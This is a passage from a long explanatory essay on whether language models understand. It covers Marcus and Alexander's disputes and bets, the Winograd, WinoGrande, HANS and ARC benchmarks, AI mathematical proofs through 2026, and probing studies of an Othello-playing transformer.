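Alexander argued that some of the apparent errors were sensible continuations. One of Marcus's prompts has someone say that they grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and leaves the model to fill in which language they speak fluently. GPT-2 and the newer GPT-3 both wrote "Spanish." Americans rarely tell one another that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess. When Alexander instead asked for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English. He also thought that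 the wording "My keys are now" in another prompt suggests that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where someone's keys are after they leave them on a table in a bar and go home, the model said they were on the table.

Marcus and Davis had anticipated this. In 2020 they got GPT-3 to answer the grape juice question correctly by rewriting it as a multiple-choice question about which mixtures are dangerous. But they objected in MIT Technology Review that nobody knows in advance which wording will work. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know.

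If rewording a question produces the right answer, the network probably had the relevant knowledge, and the failure is weak evidence that it lacked the concept. But someone who wants advice about mixing drinks needs the right answer to the wording they used. The defense that the model was writing fiction also covers only some of the failures. It doesn't explain why GPT-3, in 2022, gave 16 as the number of trophies left after starting with 15, selling five and adding one.

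### Had the models seen the answers?

Marcus pointed out in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that OpenAI might have added his examples to its secret training data. Alexander had tried to check this by giving the model a similar prompt alongside each original, and reported no sign of special treatment.

The question is more serious for GPT-4 because the magazine article had been online for well over two years and explained what a sensible answer would have been for some of the failures. One person reported that GPT-4 answered altered versions equally well, but only for a couple of the prompts. However, the published articles usually showed the wrong answer right after each prompt. A model that merely stitched together text it had seen, as Marcus and Davis described GPT-3, would have been more likely to repeat the mistake than to learn from the comment underneath.

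A retest from February 2025 avoids the problem, because the model was older than the article that published the questions and cannot have learned the answers from it. Marcus had just published a new set of errors by ChatGPT. When he asked it for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, it left some states out. He also asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Benjamin Todd, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, gave similar questions to OpenAI's o1 and found none of the errors Marcus had reported. Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, a model without o1's training in reasoning. Todd did not check every figure in the tables, and his vowel question used US states instead of Canadian provinces.

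### "Wait a year or two"

Alexander thought the dispute followed a cycle. A company releases an impressive model. A critic, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks that it fails and says they require real intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander advised anyone unhappy with a model's performance to wait a year or two.

Alexander argued that if the next model corrects a failure, that failure can't have been a symptom of whatever the models permanently lack. He did not say that such a correction proved Marcus wrong. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked mostly by matching keywords, would greet a user again if the user said "hello" mid-conversation. A new version could fix that and still be nothing like a person.

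Marcus agreed that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but he argued that nothing fundamental had changed because they still lacked the internal models of the world he had long said they needed. He cared whether failures of the same general kind kept appearing, and they did. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt had just become a popular trick. Davis got it to fail on his first try by asking when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 gave the answer as nine months, on the grounds that someone must bury the cow and a new cow takes nine months to be born. It correctly answered no when asked whether the cow would *ever* be alive again. Davis (2022) collected more of these failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* and said they were somewhat cherry-picked.

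Marcus also offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, provided that OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. Marcus would almost certainly have won, but two experts who can question a system all day can easily find "lots of examples", and winning would have shown little about how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use.

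Alexander and Marcus disagreed about where the trend was heading. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model built with deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, for instance by outscoring a ten-year-old. He had also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. If failing such questions showed that someone had no model of the world, the child would have none. Marcus could reply that the child fails for different reasons, but we can't tell whether that's true just from which answers were right or wrong.

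### The image bet

Alexander made a separate bet with a reader called Vitor about programs that draw pictures from a description. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 usually included the right objects but combined them incorrectly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly, because it had no internal world model, and that a real solution might be as hard as building human-level AI.

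They bet $100 on five prompts. Besides the fox, the prompts described a raven with a key in its mouth on the shoulder of a woman in a stained-glass library, a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if the best program available on June 1, 2025 could draw at least three of the five correctly in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

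In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had already met the terms of his bet. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had substituted robots. Readers objected to his grading, and the staff of Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, reviewed the pictures and judged that only the cat picture passed. Alexander withdrew the claim.

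| Tested | Program | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 (Alexander), 1 of 5 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 of 5 (the person who ran it), 3 of 5 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 (Alexander) |

Other people were overconfident too. At the end of 2022, 85 forecasters on the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* gave a 90% chance that one would, but none did. Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024), reported that DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly nine times out of ten but could not draw the bell, the lipstick or the key correctly. The result for Imagen 3 comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, where the score also depended on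 who judged the images.

By the deadline, GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. Gwern Branwen, the judge Alexander and Vitor had chosen, agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor's diagnosis is harder to judge than the bet. GPT-4o may have some kind of internal model of a scene. If so, Vitor could have been right about what earlier models lacked and wrong only about how hard it would be to achieve.

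In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander described the outcome as AI mastering compositionality. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), accepted that Alexander had won the bet but objected to the word "master." He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years and could have been in the training data, and that success on them did not establish a general ability. He asked GPT-4o for an image of a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model got some details wrong four times in a row.

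Marcus inferred that the program did well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones. But his new prompt was also much more complicated, and it asked for bodies and objects that rarely appear in pictures. In the same article he mentions a simpler new prompt, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and GPT-4o drew that correctly. This suggests that difficulty mattered more than familiarity. Alexander found the same limit when GPT-4o couldn't quite combine in one picture a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth.

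The kinds of failure had also changed. Marcus (2024) reports in *Don't Ride This Bike!* that by October 2022 DALL-E 2 was already confusing the relations between objects less often, but was still very poor at following instructions about an object's parts. His wheelless bicycle is an example of a failure with parts. He predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

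### Newer models and the car wash

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of all 80 text prompts on a model from 2025 or 2026. Davis's list in *Reports on Informal Experiments* includes a July 2025 rerun of his image prompts, but no rerun of the text prompts since June 2022. Current models would probably pass nearly all of the text prompts, but that would mean little because they have been online for so many years.

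People have found new questions of the same type instead. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong in all 20 trials when given only the question. Adding facts about the car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%, and combining everything Jo tried produced correct answers in all 20 trials.

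A month later, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only the instructions about situation and task, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When those instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and in none with another. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake with a car wash 50 meters away, and attributes the mistake to the stated distance distracting them from the purpose of the trip.

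Marcus and Davis complained in 2020 that nobody could know which wording would work, and that was still true of the car wash question in 2026. But this is only one question, and people wrote about it because models got it wrong. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searched for failures more systematically, using software to generate questions for eight models. It found that newer models had fewer groups of related failures than older ones, and that the remaining failures were increasingly in specialized areas of science. The car wash question is an exception to that trend, since a child could answer it. Developers have since replaced both Claude models that failed it, and any retest on their successors should also include some everyday questions that the old models got right.

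## Were the tests of understanding passed?

Some skeptics and researchers built tests and said in advance that a machine could pass them only if it had common sense, could follow an argument or could cope with something new. Machines have since passed most of these tests, and people disagree about what that shows.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis wrote most of the test items and Marcus is a co-author, so this is largely the skeptics' own account.

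A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader seems to need knowledge of the world, namely that a thing won't fit in a container if it is too big or the container is too small. The program gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" refers to. A method that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average.

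Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. He ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. This rule was harder to follow than he expected. Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, and the standard collection has just 273 sentences. Other researchers later found that 37 of them broke the rule. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees.

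Organizers ran the challenge as a competition only once, in 2016. The best of six entries scored 58% on a first round of similar pronoun problems. Over the next four years, scores on the standard collection rose quickly.

| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Recurrent language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
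| November 2019 | RoBERTa (a better-trained BERT) with extra training on similar problems | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, no extra training | 88.3% |

People scored 92% in one study of these schemas and 86.5% in another, so by 2020 the machines were about as good as people.

Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in a February 2011 email, predicting that a prize would attract very smart engineers who would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy said that year that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when he led the work behind the 72.5% score.

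### What the designers concluded

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They thought their main mistake had been to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. The challenge also tested too little. For example, the schemas contain almost nothing about what one person believes about another's beliefs, and systems never had to explain their answers. When researchers later collected explanations for the schemas, models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation.

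It is logically consistent to count failures on such a test but not successes. If anyone with common sense can work out the trophy sentences, a system that fails must lack common sense, but it may be possible to pass without it. However, the designers originally said that success would count too, and they took this back only after machines succeeded.

Kocijan and colleagues were probably right about the systems of 2019. GPT-2 got 71% of the schemas right, but in a test a year later it couldn't add one trophy to two. They cite experiments in which such models did significantly worse under stricter scoring and training conditions. Their verdict is less convincing for later systems. They suggested better tests, such as answering open questions about a long document in free form, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use language models for both every day.

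### WinoGrande

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to repair the test by making it much bigger and automatically removing the giveaways. Online workers wrote 77,000 sentences, of which 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and used it to turn the other 47,000 into vectors. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of the vectors and used each to predict the answers for the rest. If at least three quarters of the predictions for a sentence were right, it probably contained a giveaway, so it became a candidate for removal. After many rounds, about 12,000 sentences remained.

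In one pair that the method flagged, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting (or dull). A program can solve this by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loved. The tone of the words doesn't help with another pair, in which Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less (or more) time before school.

People scored 94% on the filtered test, and the best model, RoBERTa, scored 79.1%. The gap is partly due to the filtering, because the researchers had used RoBERTa to choose the items it was then tested on. Marcus and Davis's prompts had the same problem, because they had first tried them out on AI Dungeon. Training on the new dataset, WinoGrande, also helped RoBERTa reach 90.1% on the original schemas.

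By 2021 a model with extra training had reached about 91% on WinoGrande. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 reached 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt. Kocijan and colleagues criticized the test itself. More than half of the questions left after filtering had lost their twin, which had guarded against simple tricks. One item states that the tablecloths are square and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

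### A near-human score without the argument

The skeptics' best evidence about the models of the day came from researchers who looked for such giveaways. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reported the BERT result that Mitchell and Krakauer recount. Each test item has a claim, a reason and two statements, and the model must choose the statement that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

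BERT's best score in 20 training runs was 77%, only three points below the average for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because BERT had little of the background knowledge the task seemed to require. They counted words and found that in 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contained "not," and that statement was correct 61% of the time.

Next they removed the claim and the reason, leaving BERT only the two statements and no argument to understand. It still reached 71%. Finally, they added a copy of every item with the claim reversed. If the claim is now that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other statement becomes the right one. Each statement is then correct once and incorrect once, so its wording alone can't show whether it is correct. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

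Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." That was a fair description of these networks, which had trained on only 1,210 arguments, but it was not evidence that BERT, let alone a larger model, could never learn to follow an argument.

### The lawyer who called the judge

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did something similar for inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence must be true if the first one is. BERT got 84% right on a standard inference test. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it used three shortcuts, so they built HANS, a test with 15,000 items for which the shortcuts give the right answer and 15,000 for which they don't.

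| Shortcut: say yes if the second sentence... | First sentence | Second sentence (does not follow) |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a complete clause within the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

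BERT and three other models were nearly perfect when the shortcuts worked, but mostly scored below 10%, far worse than guessing, when the shortcuts misled. BERT was wrong on every pair like "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge," where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. People recruited online got only 76% right, but they did about equally well whether or not the shortcuts worked. Linguists who had not seen the test before got 97%.

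McCoy and colleagues then looked for the cause. Of the roughly 390,000 training examples, 2,158 fitted the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to discourage the shortcut. Other tests had already shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS. It also improved on some, but not all, of the kinds of sentence they had held back. The failure was real, but it came mostly from the training data, not from a limit on what such networks can learn.

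### Later models on the same controls

The original finding about BERT has held up. In a rerun reported in *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training still scored between about 1% and 10% on the misleading items. But bigger and better-trained networks score much higher. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports scores of 98% to 99% on the word-overlap part of HANS for two later networks, T5-11B and DeBERTa-v3, trained on the usual inference datasets.

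Chatbots were less consistent at first. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested models on HANS with eight solved examples from another dataset in the prompt. GPT-4 got 97% where the shortcuts worked and 64% where they misled. It did much better than BERT but still tended to follow the shortcuts. Having it analyze the grammar before answering lowered the 64% to 58%. So GPT-4, which passed all of Marcus's retested prompts, still had a weakness that researchers had described four years earlier.

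Newer models do well on stricter tests of logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested models on syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C." Six models judged more than 95% of them correctly. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on all 256 classical forms, written in ordinary words, and the model misjudged only one. It also had to explain its judgments by drawing circles that show how the categories overlap, and 16 of its 255 correct judgments came with a wrong diagram. The small version of GPT-5 judged almost as many forms correctly, 250, but drew a wrong diagram for 90 of them.

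### Checking for contamination

A model can also pass a test because its training text contained the answers. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text and found 132 of the Winograd schemas in it. GPT-3's accuracy was 2.6 points lower on the items the search had not flagged, so contamination explains only a little of the score. One of the early systems provides even better evidence, because in June 2019 it scored 89% on a version of the challenge whose test items came from schemas Davis had never published.

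Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, describe a standard way to check. They look for any run of eight tokens that a test item shares with the training text, and mark items with a lot of shared text as contaminated. The effect of contamination is then estimated as

accuracy on all items − accuracy on the clean items.

Madaan and colleagues found almost no text shared between HANS and the training data, and for the other inference tests the difference was close to zero, apart from some erratic results on one of them. They also found that accuracy rose with model size and that even one worked example in the prompt helped a lot. The check misses items that someone has paraphrased or translated. It also requires access to the training data, so they ran it on two models they had trained themselves.

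They also looked at 40 mistakes that the largest Llama 3.1 model made on an older inference test, and all 40 were on questions that people could reasonably answer differently. A higher score would then show only that a model had learned the preferences of whoever wrote the answer key.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that most tests of AI had a deeper problem. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. Developers can make a system as skilled as they like by giving it more training data or building in more knowledge, so a high score may reflect their effort and not the system's intelligence. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because people have to learn chess using a general ability to learn, but we can't infer the same about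 a chess program.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of learning them, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of (difficulty of generalization) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition. So no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many new things.

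People had often complained that critics of AI move the goalposts by saying "that's not thinking" whenever a machine succeeds. Chollet replied that these critics were right not to count success at chess, because the intelligence behind a chess program was its programmers'. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

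### A small puzzle

To measure this ability, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. One of the easier puzzles includes an example like this:

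| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top | black, black, gray | green, green, green |
| Middle | black, gray, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Bottom | gray, black, black | red, red, red |

The color of a row must depend on where its gray square is: red for left, yellow for middle and green for right. This example alone would also fit a rule that the top row always turns green, but the other examples have the gray squares in different places and rule that out. If the new grid has its gray squares on the left, right and right, from top to bottom, the answer is a red row followed by two green ones. A person can work this out in seconds without having seen the rule before.

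### Three versions of ARC

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models scored lower, with GPT-3 at 0% and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. That June Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that language models mostly fetch patterns they have memorized, and that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward general AI by five to ten years.

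Six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet announced the result himself and called it a genuine breakthrough, saying that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. But he said o3 was not yet general AI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He would accept that general AI had arrived once nobody could invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for machines.

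Chollet quickly and publicly changed his mind when results on his own test, ARC, contradicted him. He was right that scale alone would not solve ARC soon, as GPT-4o's score of 5% shows. But he misjudged how language models would develop, since o3 was a language model with additional training in reasoning.

By then he was preparing harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal.

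| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, contest winner, 2020 | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | under 1%, all leading models, March 2026 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2, and 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years before models passed it, the second lasted at most 20 months, and models had solved most of the third after eight months. In the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, which limits computing power, the best entry scored only 24%, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

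GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, the first model to do so. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified the score, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, while the 70.3% came from the standard setup, which uses the same software for every model. The 100% shows that the network can play every game with suitable software around it. But anything people build into that software counts as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula, so the 70.3% is the fairer measure of the model's own ability to handle a new game.

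*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by more than a thousandfold, and takes this as support for Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. But his formula measures efficiency relative to knowledge and experience, not money. A model trained on much of the web has an enormous amount of both before its first puzzle, even if it then solves the puzzle cheaply. The scores therefore overstate the models' intelligence by Chollet's definition, though nobody knows how to calculate by how much. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle and not intelligence in general.

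### Five uses for one rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models that solve an ARC puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. They gave five models the 400 public practice puzzles from ARC's first version. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program for the rule, recognize grids that break it, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backward from an "after" grid to a possible "before." In the puzzle with the gray squares, working backward from a green row just means putting a gray square on the right.

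The three leading commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the normal way. The five models passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Models often contradicted a rule they had just written down correctly. On 50 new, unpublished puzzles, they passed all five tasks for only 1% to 8%.

Some of the drop comes from requiring all five tasks to be right, since an 85% chance on each of five independent tasks gives only a 44% chance of passing them all. Luck matters too, since GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Beger and colleagues mostly ran the models at low effort. They checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the normal way, so there is no human score on the five tasks to compare with the 8%. Even so, the drop on new puzzles is too large to ignore. At least two of the models or their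 predecessors had trained on the public puzzles, which is the kind of practice Chollet meant by buying skill.

### From school exams to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2019 Chollet wrote that AI systems could not make sense of situations even slightly different from their training data, or take on new tasks without a lot of help from researchers. A mathematics test that year seemed to confirm this. Researchers at DeepMind trained a transformer on millions of school problems and gave it 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds. It got 14 right, which would have earned a student an E.

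Sweeping claims about reasoning continued after GPT-4 came out. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) examined its answers to 21 problems and called it "utterly incapable of reasoning," despite "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance." This was too strong even on the paper's own evidence, since a system utterly incapable of reasoning would not have such flashes. The paper also argued that no language model was likely to reason reliably, because reasoning is computationally very hard. But that difficulty concerns the worst cases, and mathematicians still prove theorems even though people can't solve those cases either.

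In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. AI had first reached the gold-medal standard there a year earlier. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Models can't have memorized the answers to that year's problems, though their training can include decades of similar ones.

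An AI cannot have memorized the answer to an open problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

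These proofs refute the claim that systems built on deep learning can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read, but they don't show that the systems work without people. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Progress has been less dramatic in the search for elliptic curves with record "rank." AI-assisted teams raised the record from 29 to 32 with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

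In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Kocijan and colleagues had made a similar objection about pronouns. The medalists worried mainly about whether people would still understand mathematics. A proof of 17 million lines can be certain without teaching anyone why the theorem is true.

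### Did the tests fail, or did the machines learn?

The argument benchmark failed as a test of BERT's understanding. BERT could score 71% without seeing the argument, so its score didn't measure how well it understood arguments. The 2019 Winograd scores mostly had the same problem. HANS did work as a test, because it distinguished BERT from later networks that had learned to use word order. The same score can therefore mean different things for different systems. To find out whether a score reflects the ability being tested, researchers have to change the test in a way that shouldn't matter to anyone with that ability and see whether the score drops.

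By that standard, current models have a good deal of behavioral understanding of everyday sentences, simple logic and mathematics. Their understanding of a new ARC rule is more uneven, since they can often apply it in one way but not in four or five others.

Test scores are weaker evidence of internal understanding than a new proof of a hard theorem. GPT-5's wrong diagrams show that a system can judge correctly and still explain its judgment incorrectly, though people also give bad explanations for good answers. No table of stored answers could contain a new proof, so something inside the system must have tracked the mathematics, but the proof alone doesn't show what.

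The tests provide little evidence about semantic understanding. The ARC grids contain no words, and anyone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning can argue that a model resolves pronouns using only patterns in linguistic form. Mathematics may be an exception, as it was for the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment.

Mitchell, who is also one of the researchers behind PotARCin, thinks that existing tests are inadequate for machines. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans was watching his questioners, who unconsciously relaxed when he reached the right number of taps. A psychologist discovered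 this by having people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, which Hans then got wrong.

Mitchell and Krakauer had wondered whether it would still make sense to call a model's correlations "shortcuts" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. It would not make sense for behavioral understanding, because a shortcut is a pattern that stops working when someone changes the test. The Riemann hypothesis was a test close to the psychologist's experiment with the horse. Alpöge could steer Claude toward a promising approach, but he could not have given away the proof, because nobody knew it.

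## Do models represent what text describes?

Marcus and Davis wrote in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more." This is a claim about the inside of the network, but their evidence was its answers. In one of their prompts, someone dropped their clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday, hasn't picked them up yet and asks where they are. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes." A network might represent where the clothes are and still answer this badly, and BERT's success on arguments it hadn't seen shows that a good answer can come from a shortcut.

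Researchers have since looked inside networks to see what they compute. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so the researchers had to use other models. Their results show what this kind of training can produce, but not what GPT-3 had learned.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the situation the text describes. For example, if the text is a list of moves in a board game, a probe might predict whether a certain square holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Researchers run the network on many games, recording its activations and what is on the square after each move. They train the probe on most of these records, without changing the network's weights, and test it on the rest.

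A linear probe is the simplest kind. For each possible answer it computes a weighted sum of the activations,

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and it picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network in its own right, so it can find patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

An accurate probe is not enough to show that the network represents the board. The activations carry information about the moves, so a powerful probe might work out the position from them by itself. To check, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and see whether it does as well. A bigger problem is that the network might contain information about the board without using it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information.

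Researchers address this second problem with interventions. They change the activations partway through the calculation so that the probe reads a different board, then let the network finish. If the network's next move fits the altered board, the network was using the representation, and if the move doesn't change, it wasn't using what the probe found.

### The Othello experiments

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the current colors of discs all over the board, which a list of moves doesn't show.

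Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, wrote each one as a list of squares such as E3 and C5, and trained a small transformer to predict the next move. The input included no board or rules, and nothing in it indicated that B4 is next to C4. The network's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

The network could not have done this by memorizing games. Othello has four possible opening moves. Li and colleagues removed all the games that began with one of those moves from the training data, and the network's error rate was still only 0.02% on games it had not been trained on.

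Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board inside the network. Their best nonlinear probe misjudged 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Linear probes misjudged at least 20%, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form.

That conclusion turned out to be wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to tell "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white, where "mine" means the color of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. This is a sensible way to describe the board because the rules are the same for both players, but earlier researchers hadn't thought of it. A failed probe may just mean that the researchers tested for the wrong distinction.

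Both groups also edited the activations. Li and colleagues changed them until their probe classified one disc as the other color. They had to do this at several consecutive layers, because otherwise the later layers partly restored the original board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding a vector for "mine" or "yours," and they erased a disc by adding one for "empty."

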